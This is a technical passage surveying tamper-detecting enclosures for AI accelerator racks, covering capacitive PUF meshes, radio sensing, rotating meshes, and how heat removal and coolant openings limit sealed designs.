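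Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, add that a circuit that uses little enough power to run on a battery cannot measure the enclosure very sensitively. Two prototypes illustrate this tradeoff. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a simple mesh monitor and its data link need 0.2 milliamperes, or about 1.7 ampere-hours a year, close to the capacity of one small lithium cell. The capacitive circuit that Immler and colleagues built draws 0.6 watts, which would drain a 100 watt-hour laptop battery in a week.

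This objection is weaker for AI hardware than for a plug-in card. A rack that uses 227 kilowatts can easily spare a few hundred watts for sensors, and it has room for a battery large enough to cover a power cut. Long periods in transit or storage are still a problem.

The alternative to a battery is to use the mesh as a PUF, which derives the key from random variations in the wall. At the factory, the circuit measures the differential capacitances, derives a key from them, encrypts the sensitive data and discards the key. It stores helper data to correct for small changes in later measurements. Each time the machine starts, the circuit checks for cut or short-circuited electrodes, measures the capacitances again and rebuilds the key. If someone drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements should change by more than the helper data can correct, so the circuit would produce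 the wrong key and the data would stay unreadable.

A PUF replaces the battery only while the machine is off. While the machine is running, the key and the decrypted data are in memory, so the mesh must also act as a live sensor. In the design by Immler and colleagues, the circuit trips if a differential value moves too far from its start-up level or changes too quickly, or if an absolute value differs from the average by more than 15 per cent. The device still needs enough stored energy to finish erasing its memory if someone cuts the power.

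To rebuild the key, the circuit has to average repeated measurements of the whole cover to reduce noise. One pass takes about 0.04 seconds, ten take 0.38 seconds, and twenty take 0.77 seconds. This delay matters little when a server takes minutes to start, but it would be far too long for responding to an attack, so the circuit relies on quicker checks for cut or short-circuited electrodes to do that.

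### Tests on 115 flexible covers

Immler and colleagues had their covers made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology, which many factories offer. Each cover protects a 140 by 140 mm area and has 16 electrodes in each layer. The tracks are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so any 0.3 mm hole must cut at least one electrode in each layer. Measuring the electrodes of one layer in pairs gives 8 × 16 = 128 differential values per cover.

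The team measured 115 covers to estimate the entropy, or unpredictability, of these values. A key with *n* bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one chosen at random from 2^*n* possibilities. The values varied between covers with a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, while the noise after ten repetitions was about 0.5 femtofarads. Each value therefore supplied about 5.2 bits, and the whole cover about 665 bits under ideal conditions. Neighbouring values were not fully independent, but an attacker who knew all the values around a missing one would still face about 3.1 bits of uncertainty about it.

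Temperature reduces the usable entropy. To get the same key every time, the circuit sorts each value into one of a set of intervals, which must be wide enough to absorb both noise and drift:

interval width = 2 × 3.29 × noise + 2 × drift

The factor of 3.29 standard deviations covers 99.9 per cent of the noise. The team tested three covers from −20 to +60 °C and found a drift of up to 1.7 femtofarads in a representative group of values, after correcting for shifts common to the group. The resulting interval width of about 7 femtofarads leaves 40 intervals, which give about 4.2 bits per value, or about 530 bits per cover.

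In the ageing test, the team repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C at 85 per cent humidity. Most values returned almost exactly to their starting levels. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which had no potting to hold them in place. The measuring circuit was not aged, so the results apply only to the covers.

The attack tests began with single 0.3 mm holes. The check for cut electrodes would have caught every hole that severed one, so the team switched it off to see whether the PUF alone would detect the damage. Each hole disturbed at least 23 values, because 16 depend on one pair of electrodes, 8 depend on an electrode in the other layer, and one value belongs to both groups. By the most cautious count, that is enough to destroy about 80 bits of the key. In one of the covers, 47 values moved out of their intervals.

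Repairing the damage gave the attacker a better chance of finding the key. After the team drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the four severed electrodes, 18 values were still wrong. After it repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only 8 were wrong, and the team concedes that an attacker who could read the rest might find the key by trial and error. The absolute measurement still revealed the damage in both cases. The repairs were easier than real ones would be, at least for the larger hole, because the team did part of the work before mounting the cover. Immler and colleagues suggest using materials that are harder to repair, as the Gore envelope already does.

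X-ray images of the mesh did not reveal the values. The team did not test removing the whole cover, which they expected would severely damage it. They considered only holes of at least 0.3 mm. They said they were aiming for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, but a state attacking AI chips would probably have better equipment and more practice.

### Tolerating heat without tolerating drills

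The error correction that makes a PUF reliable can also help an attacker, because helper data that repairs the key after a warm day may also repair some of the damage to the key from a drill. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies this conflict using measurements from the 2019 covers.

The drift was larger than the representative group had suggested. Even after correction, most values at 60 °C differed from their level at 20 °C by up to 9 femtofarads, and some by about 20. The earlier intervals of 7 femtofarads therefore look too narrow for the full temperature range. Drilling produced a different pattern, changing a few groups of values a great deal and the others less.

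Garb and colleagues used this difference to design a better error-correcting code. They simulated 100,000 sets of measurements to find which parts of the encoded message survive noise and heat, and which of those also survive drilling. The code puts the secret in the parts that can be recovered only if the cover is undamaged, and random data in the parts that an attacker could also recover.

In the simulation, a cover produced a 306-bit secret, and an attacker who had drilled a hole would still have faced about 2^100 possibilities. At 20 °C, the key came out wrong between one and four times in a million attempts. A more tolerant design is less secure. The security level was 163 bits with a 5 per cent chance of error in each part of the message, but fell to 100 bits when the limit was one error in a million.

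The design works from +5 to +35 °C, which is similar to the range of commercial security modules. The inside of an enclosure full of accelerators could easily be warmer, so a designer would have to keep the mesh close to room temperature or accept a lower security level.

In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated how many capacitances any such scheme needs. In a practical scenario, 128-bit security requires at least 459 values with eight intervals each, whereas the 2019 cover had 128 values. 1,400 values are enough when a basic attack destroys 18 per cent of them, the share that a single hole destroyed in that cover (23 of 128). A small PUF enclosure therefore needs a denser mesh than the one Immler and colleagues tested. Maringer and Hiller also proved that earlier schemes could not reach the required security without leaking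 information about the key through the helper data.

### Anti-Tamper Radio

Radio can protect an enclosed space without a mesh in every wall. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and sent signals from one to the other. Each signal reflects many times off the walls and components, and the copies that arrive reinforce or weaken each other. Opening the case or inserting a metal object changes the paths, which changes the signal's strength at some frequencies.

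Their system measures 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares each with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. If the signal strength at one frequency was *b* in the reference and is now *a*, the deviation is:

deviation = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

The deviation is 0 when the signal has not changed and approaches 1 when it has changed greatly. Doubling the strength gives 1 − 4 ÷ 5 = 0.2, whether the signal was strong or weak to begin with. The system averages the deviations over all the frequencies and trips if the average exceeds a threshold.

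To simulate attacks, a robot lowered needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. The first target was an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm. A needle 0.3 mm thick had a noticeable effect from a depth of about 10 mm, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to depth and thickness. The system reliably detected even a 0.1 mm needle at a depth of 16 mm.

A needle is easy to detect in an empty box because waves bounce around for a long time and pass the needle repeatedly. Adding a computer mainboard or a sheet of radio-absorbing plastic reduced the needle's effect, but the system could still detect a 0.3 mm needle at every position when the robot inserted it 45 mm. Sensitivity was lower near the walls, where the field is weak. The insensitive zone can extend about a quarter of a wavelength from the walls, which is 0.8 to 3.7 cm at these frequencies.

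The team next tested a working Dell server, 9 cm high, with fans and two processors. Its radio response changed whenever the fans started or the processors became busy. For ten days the team switched the processor load between 0 and 100 per cent, in a cycle of about three hours, while the robot inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm. The deviation rose and fell with the load even without the needle, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would have missed some insertions.

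Staat and colleagues reduced this problem by taking 300 measurements under random processor loads before the attacks began. They then ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies with the largest deviations. This requires no knowledge of what an attack looks like, so a manufacturer could do it for every unit. With the threshold set to give no false trips, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. When two radio chips costing less than five dollars each replaced the laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

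All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The team had found another region where components blocked the waves and a needle had little effect, and left it out of the long test. Protecting that region would take more antennas. The threshold also came from the same ten days of data, whereas a real product would need a threshold that is set in advance and works for years.

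Other simplifications make the result harder to interpret. The tests used existing holes, and drilling a new one would probably disturb the signal more, which would help the defender. But the team tested only fully metallic needles, and an attacker who knew the system in detail could look for tools and positions that disturb the signal less. A measurement took a quarter of a second with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips, and the prototype averaged ten measurements, so a quick intrusion might be over before the alarm. The system also needs a battery because it must treat any power loss as a possible break-in.

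### Radio with a reconfigurable surface

Using 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum can cause interference and regulatory problems. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tried to use much less. They added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Each reflector has two settings that shift the reflected wave differently, so the board can change the radio paths inside the case in 2^64 ways.

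The team inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The system missed none of the insertions when it used the full 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, but missed 77 per cent with only 20 megahertz and the reflectors in a fixed setting. Adjusting the reflectors until the received signal was as weak as possible helped considerably. A weak signal means many waves are cancelling each other out, and a small disturbance easily upsets that cancellation.

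The reflectors also reduced the effect of a fan. The team searched for a setting in which the signal stayed steady while the fan was running, and compared it with random settings:

| Reflector setting | When the team set the threshold | False alarms with the fan on | Missed needles with the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
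| Optimised | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

The optimised setting is clearly better, but a system that misses one needle in five is not yet good enough to protect valuable keys on its own. The reflectors can also help counter an attacker who transmits a false signal to hide an intrusion. If their setting is secret and changes at random, the attacker cannot predict which signal to send. In simulated attacks based on real measurements, these random changes kept the miss rate below 10 per cent at the best frequencies.

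Liquid-cooled AI trays have no fans, which removes one of the main disturbances in these experiments, but their shape is less favourable. In a Vera Rubin rack, 27 trays and four power shelves share a cabinet 2.3 metres high, so a tray can be no more than about 7 cm high on average. Much of the space inside is therefore close to a wall, where the radio is least sensitive. Higher frequencies would make this insensitive zone thinner. At 20 gigahertz, a quarter of a wavelength is less than 4 mm.

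### A rotating mesh

Götte and Scheuermann propose making a coarse mesh hard to attack by spinning it. The protected computer stays still while a cage of ordinary circuit boards with mesh tracks rotates around it. An attacker would have to work on the mesh as it moves or stop the cage first.

An accelerometer on the cage detects any attempt to slow the rotation. At a distance *r* from the axis and a rotation speed *ω*, it measures an acceleration of *ω*²*r*, which is about 110 times the acceleration of gravity at 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis. Halving the speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, a change that any commercial accelerometer can measure. Nobody could rotate with the cage and work on it by hand, because the acceleration is far more than a person could endure.

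The mesh can have gaps that let air through to cool the computer, as long as some part of the mesh sweeps past every point in each revolution. Power and data reach the computer through a hollow shaft, which is the main weak point because the mesh moves slowly near the axis. The motor also needs backup power. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that it uses 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last about ten hours.

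Their prototype has room for a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. A small drone motor turns the cage, a lamp shining on solar cells powers the monitoring circuit, and an infrared link carries its reports. With the frame clamped to a workbench, the cage vibrated but exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the power and infrared links kept working. After calibration, the accelerometer readings closely matched the theory. The team argues that the prototype would resist a skilled opponent but did not test this by attacking it.

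A rack would be very awkward to enclose in such a rotating cage. To clear the corners of a cabinet 0.6 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep, the cage would need to be at least 1.25 metres across. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, its rim would move at about 235 kilometres per hour. The coolant pipes and up to 180 network cables would have to pass through the shaft. The idea is more plausible for a small enclosure around a guarantee processor, where an operator can accept a moving part in exchange for a cheap mesh.

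### From a plug-in card to a rack

The length of track in a mesh is the area divided by the spacing. With one track every 0.3 mm, a square cover with sides of 140 mm needs:

0.14 m × 0.14 m ÷ 0.0003 m ≈ 65 m

A rack measuring 0.6 by 1.1 by 2.2 metres has a surface of 8.8 square metres and needs about 29 kilometres of conductor for its mesh. The slightly larger Vera Rubin rack would need about 32 kilometres. The table also includes a server the size of the one in the radio experiment, and shows how much a short circuit across a 5 by 5 mm patch would change the resistance if the whole mesh were one loop.

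| Object | Surface | Track length | Equivalent number of 140 mm covers | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm cover | 0.02 m² | 65 m | 1 | 0.13% |
| Server, 45 × 76 × 9 cm | 0.9 m² | 3 km | 46 | 0.003% |
| Rack, 0.6 × 1.1 × 2.2 m | 8.8 m² | 29 km | 449 | 0.0003% |

A single loop around a rack is impractical. If it were copper, a temperature change of less than a thousandth of a degree would alter its resistance as much as the short circuit would. It would also be hard to make without defects. Even if 99 per cent of 140 mm covers had no defects, a sheet with 449 times the area would have none only about 1 per cent of the time (0.99^449 ≈ 0.01).

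The designer can avoid both problems by dividing the wall into panels, testing each panel before assembly and measuring it separately. With panels like those of Immler and colleagues, the measuring circuits for a rack would draw about 270 watts, which is negligible compared with the power the accelerators use. The joints between panels are then the difficult part, because each one is a possible gap in the mesh and has to withstand vibration and repeated heating.

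Panels also complicate a PUF. A single hole damages only a few dozen of the roughly 57,000 values on a whole rack, so a correcting code that covered them all could easily repair the damage and leave the breach undetected. Each panel therefore needs its own key, and the rack's master key has to depend on all of them. If each panel produced a wrong key once in a million starts, the rack would fail to start about once in 2,200 attempts, which might be acceptable if the operator can try again. Measuring the panels one after another would take nearly three minutes, so each panel, or small group of panels, needs its own measuring circuit.

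Radio avoids the kilometres of track that a mesh needs, but a whole rack is harder to monitor this way than a single server. A rack has nearly 50 times the volume of the server that Staat and colleagues tested, so a needle disturbs a much smaller share of the waves. The metal trays also divide the rack into compartments that a signal from outside may hardly enter. A separate set of antennas in each tray is more promising, because a tray is close in size to the server in which the method worked. This arrangement still needs testing with accelerators running at full power and coolant flowing through the tray.

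Switches scale easily, since a rack needs only a few for each door and removable panel. Light, temperature and voltage sensors are small and cheap enough to put in every tray. None of these can replace a mesh or radio, because a careful attacker could drill through a wall without triggering them.

For a rack or tray that has to be ready soon, the most realistic combination is switches on every opening, radio inside each tray and a coarse mesh on the walls that are easiest to reach. Covering the whole rack with Atalla-style tracks, 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, would take about 4.4 kilometres of track and would reliably detect holes of 3 mm or more. The fine mesh can go around the guarantee processor and its keys, where a cover on each side of the circuit board would take about 130 metres of track.

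## Removing kilowatts of heat from a sealed enclosure

An accelerator turns almost all of its electrical power into heat, which has to cross the enclosure's boundary. Petrie and Aarne describe two layouts. In the first, the boundary passes between the chip and its cold plate, so the cold plate and all the coolant stay outside. The wall needs no coolant openings, but all the heat has to pass through the sensing layer. In the second, the boundary surrounds both the chip and the cold plate. The chip keeps its normal cooling, but the heat still has to leave through a more distant wall, usually in coolant that flows through openings.

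### Conducting heat through the sensing layer

When heat flows through a flat layer, the side nearer the source is hotter than the other side by:

ΔT = P·t ÷ (k·A)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *t* the thickness in metres, *A* the area in square metres and *k* the material's thermal conductivity in watts per metre per kelvin (W/m·K). A difference of one kelvin (K) equals a difference of one degree Celsius.

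NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Suppose this heat leaves through 16 square centimetres, roughly the combined area of the chip's two large pieces of silicon. A flexible security mesh is mostly plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.2 W/m·K. If the plastic is 0.1 mm thick, like a sheet of paper, the difference is:

1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 K

No accelerator could run like that. A polymer filled with heat-conducting particles might reach a thermal conductivity of 5 W/m·K, which would reduce the temperature difference to 15 K. For a Rubin accelerator at 2,300 watts and the same area, the difference would be 29 K.

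Whether 29 K is tolerable depends on the gap between the coolant temperature and the chip's limit. Rubin's coolant can be as warm as 45 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses a silicon limit of 110 °C in a worked example. With those figures, the temperature can drop by at most 65 K between the silicon and the coolant, and the filled polymer would account for nearly half of that. The operator could compensate with colder coolant, but that would require more refrigeration.

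Heat also leaves a chip unevenly. Ko and colleagues cite heat fluxes of up to 106 watts per square centimetre in AI chips, compared with an average of 75 in the B200 calculation above. At 106, the filled polymer adds 21 K instead of 15. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (Liu, 2026) uses an algorithm to direct coolant channels towards the hottest parts of NVIDIA's GB200 unit. A sensing layer between the chip and the cold plate would make those parts hotter.

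Ceramics are more promising than plastics. Aluminium nitride, an electrical insulator common in power electronics, has a thermal conductivity of about 170 W/m·K, so a plate 0.5 mm thick would add only about 4 K of temperature rise at 2,300 watts. The joints on either side of the plate would add more. Tracks on a ceramic plate could act as the mesh. Immler and colleagues mention an existing tamper-detecting housing with ceramic or plastic covers.

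But a thin wall gives the attacker an advantage. Unbolting the cold plate exposes the sensing layer, and the silicon is less than a millimetre behind it. The gap was 7.4 mm in the cover that Immler and colleagues built.

### Potting at a kilowatt

The same formula rules out potting an accelerator in resin. Götte and Scheuermann consider a block of resin 5 by 5 cm and 5 mm thick, with a conductivity of 1 W/m·K, which they take as average for a resin sold as thermally conductive. The temperature difference across the block is 2 K for every watt that passes through it. If the chip can run 60 K hotter than the air, it can give off 30 watts. A good processor cooler adds only about 0.1 K per watt, so the same chip could give off about 600 watts without the resin.

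To conduct 1,200 watts, the resin block would need a temperature difference of 2,400 K across it. Limiting that difference to 60 K would take either a resin with a thermal conductivity of 40 W/m·K or a 0.125 mm layer of the original resin, which would be too thin to slow a drill much.

Götte and Scheuermann see the effect of this limit in commercial products. Thales reports 20,000 digital signatures a second for one of its best security modules, while Götte and Scheuermann measured 36,000 a second on a single laptop processor core using 2 watts. The gap fits the estimate, though heat is probably not the only reason for it, since makers of security modules also choose older and simpler processors.

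### How much coolant has to cross the wall

If the cold plate is inside the boundary, coolant has to carry the heat out. The flow it takes is:

flow = P ÷ (c × temperature rise)

For water, *c* is 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin. A rack that gives off 120 kilowatts into water that warms by 10 K needs:

120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kg per second, or 172 litres a minute

This agrees with the 170 to 195 litres a minute that Alliance Chemical, a coolant supplier, gives for racks of 120 to 130 kilowatts. A rise of 10 K is realistic for current hardware, since coolant in NVIDIA's example for Rubin enters at 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. NVIDIA's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol and holds slightly less heat than pure water, so the flow needed is about 5 per cent higher.

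At a speed of 2 metres a second, 172 litres a minute needs a pipe with a bore of about 43 mm, and a second pipe of the same size for the return. The bore shrinks with the square root of the power, so smaller enclosures have smaller openings but not in proportion:

| Enclosed hardware | Heat | Flow at a 10 K rise | Bore at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin accelerator | 2.3 kW | 3.3 L/min | 6 mm |
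| One Vera Rubin tray | about 12.6 kW | 18 L/min | 14 mm |
| Rack of the previous generation | 120 kW | 172 L/min | 43 mm |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 325 L/min | 59 mm |

The tray's figure is the rack's heat divided by 18, which is a little too high because the switch trays produce some of it.

A fine mesh is meant to detect a hole 0.3 mm wide. The 43 mm pipe is more than 140 times as wide and has about 20,000 times the area. Even the 6 mm pipe for one accelerator is large enough to be useful to an attacker. Immler and colleagues estimate that stripping the packaging from a chip through a single hole would require a hole 3 to 6 mm wide.

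Designers can make the pipes narrower by pumping faster or letting the coolant warm up more. A 20 K rise halves the flow and reduces the bore for 120 kilowatts to 30 mm, but the last chips on the loop then get warmer coolant. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a product page for the rack generation before Vera Rubin, lists one-inch couplings on a 200-kilowatt cooling unit. One inch is still about 85 times the width of the hole the mesh should detect.

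### Blocking the path through a pipe

The simplest protection is to bend the pipe. The two right angles in MIRI's conduits stop a straight drill, but a flexible probe or thin cable can follow a bend, especially in a pipe several centimetres wide.

MIRI is concerned about hidden communication, and its survey treats coolant as one of the paths. An optical fibre inside the coolant pipe would be hard to see. Ultrasound travels well through water, and a voltage signal can also travel through it. MIRI estimates that a voltage signal could carry hundreds of kilobits a second through a column of coolant 2 metres long and one square centimetre in cross-section, even though treated coolant conducts electricity poorly.

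The survey's remedy is to let the water fall through open air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. The gap interrupts sound and electrical signals, and an inspector can see any cable that crosses it. The design has practical drawbacks that the survey does not discuss. The water loses its pressure when it falls into the open tank, so the enclosure needs its own pump. The water also picks up oxygen, which promotes corrosion in cold plates. The design suits a rack or a room better than a tray 7 cm high.

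Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with a porous barrier. For air, they describe a metal-coated foam with no line of sight through its pores into the enclosure. Radio signals would be used to sense the foam's particular shape, so drilling through it would change the measured signal. They suggest a similar layer could let liquid through.

Radio sensing may be poor at detecting a drill in metal foam. The foam is a good shield because its pores are much smaller than the wavelength. A round 3 mm pore blocks waves below about 59 GHz, and the server experiments in radio sensing used 2 to 9 GHz. Those waves would reflect from the inner face of the foam and reveal little about its depth, so a drill might be nearly through before the signal changed. Water in the coolant makes sensing harder, because it absorbs microwaves within millimetres to a few centimetres at these frequencies and its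 electrical properties change with temperature. Instead of radio sensing, the designer could put an ordinary mesh on the inner face or measure the foam's electrical resistance.

A perforated plate might do the same job for liquid with parts that are easier to check. Matching the area of a 43 mm bore would take about 20,000 holes, each 0.3 mm wide. If the plate were 10 mm thick, water flowing through it at 2 metres a second would lose less than a tenth of an atmosphere of pressure, which a rack's pumps could overcome. These figures come from arithmetic alone. A second plate with its holes offset would block thin wires, and mesh tracks between the holes would break if someone widened a hole. The plate would also act as a fine filter and could clog.

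### A closed loop with the heat exchanger in the wall

Petrie and Aarne's other option for liquid cooling keeps the coolant that touches the cold plates permanently inside the enclosure. This coolant circulates in a closed loop and transfers its heat through a liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger at the boundary. Thin metal plates usually separate the two liquids, so an attacker who pushed a tool up the outside pipe would hit a plate before reaching the inner loop.

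A hole in the plate would connect the two loops, so a pressure sensor could detect it if the loops were kept at different pressures. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1988 patent for a similar scheme, in which a conduit full of pressurised gas protects a communication cable.

Because of the exchanger, the chips' coolant is slightly warmer than the coolant outside, by a difference known as the approach temperature. GIGABYTE's in-rack 200-kilowatt unit has an approach of 4 K, and Ko and colleagues use 2 K in their example. A Vera Rubin rack's 227 kilowatts would raise the GIGABYTE unit's approach to roughly 4.5 K if the approach scaled with the load, so the rack would need a somewhat larger unit.

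Most liquid-cooled data centres already have one such exchanger between the building's water and the racks' coolant, in a coolant distribution unit. Putting this unit in the enclosure wall makes the coolant reaching the chips no warmer, whereas adding a second exchanger there adds its approach temperature to that of the existing one. The industry body ASHRAE classes cooling systems by the warmest water the building supplies. Ko and colleagues list the classes as W17, W27, W32, W40, W45 and W+, where the number is that temperature in degrees Celsius.

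Rubin's coolant limit is 45 °C. With one exchanger and a 2 K approach, the building can supply water at up to 43 °C, so class W40 is sufficient. Adding a wall exchanger with a 4 K approach lowers that maximum to 39 °C. W40 water can then be slightly too warm, so the building has to meet W32.

The extra cooling energy depends on climate. NVIDIA quotes an industry estimate that each degree of warmer water saves about 4 per cent of cooling energy in a chiller plant, so a 4 K penalty would raise cooling energy by roughly 15 per cent. In a cool place where outdoor radiators provide all the cooling, the penalty might matter only on the hottest days. An operator could also accept warmer coolant at the chips, but *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a survey of computing's energy use, warns that warmer inlet water causes temperature spikes in the silicon.

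An exchanger also lets the mesh cover the whole boundary without a gap. Heat has only 16 square centimetres to cross in a mesh directly over a chip, but far more in an exchanger. If each square metre of plate passes 5 kilowatts per kelvin, a typical value for water, then carrying 120 kilowatts with a 4 K difference takes 6 square metres. Over that area, a 0.1 mm layer of ordinary plastic would add 10 K, and the filled polymer only 0.4 K. The drawback is manufacturing, because the extra mesh would have an area about two-thirds that of the rack's outer surface and would sit inside a stack of plates that has to hold pressure for years.

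The closed loop suits a rack better than a tray. A rack has space for a heat exchanger and spare pumps, as GIGABYTE's unit shows. Giving each of the 27 trays in a Vera Rubin rack its own loop would require at least 27 pumps, and the tray enclosures are already full.

### Air cooling and the heat that cold plates miss

Older accelerators that depend on fans are much harder to enclose. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* puts the heat capacity of liquid coolants at up to four times that of air, which is correct for water by weight. By volume, the ratio is about 3,500. Removing 120 kilowatts with air that warms by 10 K takes about 10 cubic metres of air a second. At an air speed of 5 metres a second, that flow needs an opening of 2 square metres, which is larger than the front of the rack.

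Even a single 10-kilowatt server with eight older accelerators needs an opening of about 0.17 square metres, roughly its entire front panel, and another at the back. Foam or baffles in these openings would slow the air, so the fans would have to work harder. Götte and Scheuermann say that running a duct through the boundary of a conventional module requires complex and costly siphon-like constructions, so manufacturers rely on conduction alone. Their rotating mesh avoids the need for these constructions but is impractical around a rack.

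Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that most data centres still used fans. A programme to retrofit the accelerators in those data centres would therefore need a way to handle air cooling. One realistic option is to enclose a whole row or room, so that the air circulates inside the boundary and transfers its heat to water-cooled coils, and only water pipes need to cross the wall for cooling.

Liquid-cooled racks can still release enough heat into the air to be a problem in a sealed enclosure. Cold plates cover the processors, but memory modules, drives, network parts and power converters also produce heat. Lenovo gives its GB300 rack a design power of 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155, and says about 10 per cent of the heat goes into the air. A second Lenovo page lists 18 kilowatts of heat going into air and 118 into liquid, which makes the air share 13 per cent.

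A sealed cabinet cannot lose 18 kilowatts through its walls. Still air carries away about 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference, so walls with ten square metres of surface would have to be 180 K hotter than the room. The enclosure would need fans and a water-cooled radiator inside. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the power supplies in the earlier GB200 rack are air-cooled. Moving those power shelves inside the boundary would avoid an opening for thick copper conductors, but would add to the heat the air has to remove.

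The Rubin generation is much easier to seal. NVIDIA says liquid cools every chip and networking component. Its engineers redesigned the cooling of the secondary parts and routed the liquid through a single inlet and outlet. The servers have solid front panels instead of the perforated covers used on air-cooled models. Warm surfaces still release some heat into the air inside the cabinet. If 1 per cent of a rack's 227 kilowatts escaped this way, a sealed cabinet's walls would settle about 23 K above room temperature.

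### Two-phase and immersion cooling

In two-phase cooling, the liquid boils on the cold plate. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without raising the temperature, so less liquid has to flow. Rich Bonner of Accelsius, which sells two-phase systems, says in an article reposted by longform.social that they need four to nine times less liquid at the chip than single-phase water cooling. The supply pipe for a 120-kilowatt rack could then shrink from 43 mm to between 14 and 21 mm. The return pipe may be no smaller than before, because it carries vapour, which takes up much more space than liquid. Condensing the vapour inside the boundary would avoid the wide return pipe but would turn the design back into a closed loop with a heat exchanger.

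Bonner also says his system performs 6 to 8 degrees better than water. If this holds in practice, the gain would more than make up for adding a wall exchanger with a 4 K approach.

Immersion cooling submerges the whole server in a fluid that does not conduct electricity, cooling every component without airflow. It would also suit a tamper-responsive enclosure because the tank is already a closed vessel and a falling fluid level could reveal a leak or a hole. However, Ko and colleagues report that cost and the difficulty of converting existing data halls limit its adoption, while direct-to-chip cooling has become standard for AI racks.

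Immersion cooling still needs large openings if the fluid itself crosses the enclosure wall. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, calculates that removing 84 kilowatts takes 168 litres a minute of an immersion fluid that warms by 19 K. That flow needs a 42 mm bore, the same size as for removing 120 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 K. The pipes through the wall can be much smaller if the fluid stays inside and a water coil runs through the tank, because water needs only about 64 litres a minute to remove the same 84 kilowatts with a 19 K rise.

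The fluid may complicate tamper sensing. Bubbles and currents would disturb a radio signal, much as fans do in an air-cooled server. The mesh, its glue and its connectors would also have to survive years of contact with the fluid.

### Temperature limits of existing modules

Commercial tamper sensors were designed for cooler surroundings than a current AI rack. Immler and colleagues report that IBM specifies an operating range of 10 to 35 °C for its 4765 module, and that such modules generally have a narrower range than ordinary chips, partly because of the battery. With coolant entering at 45 °C, already 10 degrees above IBM's upper limit, and leaving at 55 °C, the air inside a sealed Rubin rack would probably be around 50 °C.

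A mesh may still work at 50 °C. Immler and colleagues tested their covers at up to 60 °C, although they and later researchers measured drift that makes it harder to derive a stable key at that temperature. A designer can either qualify the sensors and battery for a warmer range or keep them cool.

The mesh on the outer walls may be fairly easy to keep cool. A centimetre of insulating foam between the mesh and the hot air inside would hold the mesh at about 30 °C in a 25 °C room. But liquid-cooled servers let operators run warmer rooms, which NVIDIA presents as an advantage, and in a 35 °C room the mesh would be near 40 °C even with the foam. The sensors around the coolant openings are harder to insulate because they have to sit close to the pipes.

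An attacker could also chill the memory through the coolant pipe, without touching the enclosure wall, so that it keeps its keys after losing power. They could replace the normal coolant with one that stays liquid far below freezing, cool the chips through the existing cold plates, then cut the power and break in. The enclosure therefore needs temperature sensors at the coolant inlet and beside the key memory. In buildings with chilled water, the low-temperature trip point must be set carefully to avoid false trips, since ASHRAE allows water as cold as 2 °C in every class.

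### Leaks, stopped pumps and blocked channels

Staff can see a coolant leak in an open rack, disconnect the tray and wipe it up, but a leak in a sealed enclosure goes unseen while coolant collects around conductors that carry thousands of amperes. If a hose came off and the pumps kept supplying the tray at its normal rate of about 18 litres a minute, coolant would cover a 45 by 80 cm tray floor to a depth of 1 cm in about 12 seconds.

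NVIDIA builds leak detection into its GB200 rack. In a sealed enclosure, the same sensors would need to trigger an automatic shutdown that first cuts power to the accelerators and then closes valves in the coolant pipes. The tamper circuit and its battery have to keep running throughout the leak and shutdown, so they should be mounted high in the enclosure, above any pooled coolant. A drain would limit the damage, but it would add another opening that needs its own bend and sensor.

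An advantage of a closed inner loop is that it can spill only the coolant it holds. A slow leak is still serious, because the loop loses pressure over weeks, nobody can top it up without a connection through the wall, and the pump eventually draws in air.

When the coolant stops, a chip overheats within seconds. Suppose a 2,300-watt accelerator has a cold plate with half a kilogram of copper. Ignoring the little water left in the plate, it warms by about 12 K a second:

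2,300 ÷ (0.5 × 385) ≈ 12 K per second

A chip running 30 K below its temperature limit would reach that limit about two and a half seconds after the pump stopped. No operator could respond in time, so the hardware has to reduce the chip's power automatically. This protects the chip whether the pump is inside or outside the boundary, but a failed pump inside can't be repaired without opening the enclosure. GIGABYTE's in-rack unit has two pumps in case one fails. A magnetic-drive pump, a type common in chemical plants, would keep the motor outside and turn the impeller through a solid wall.

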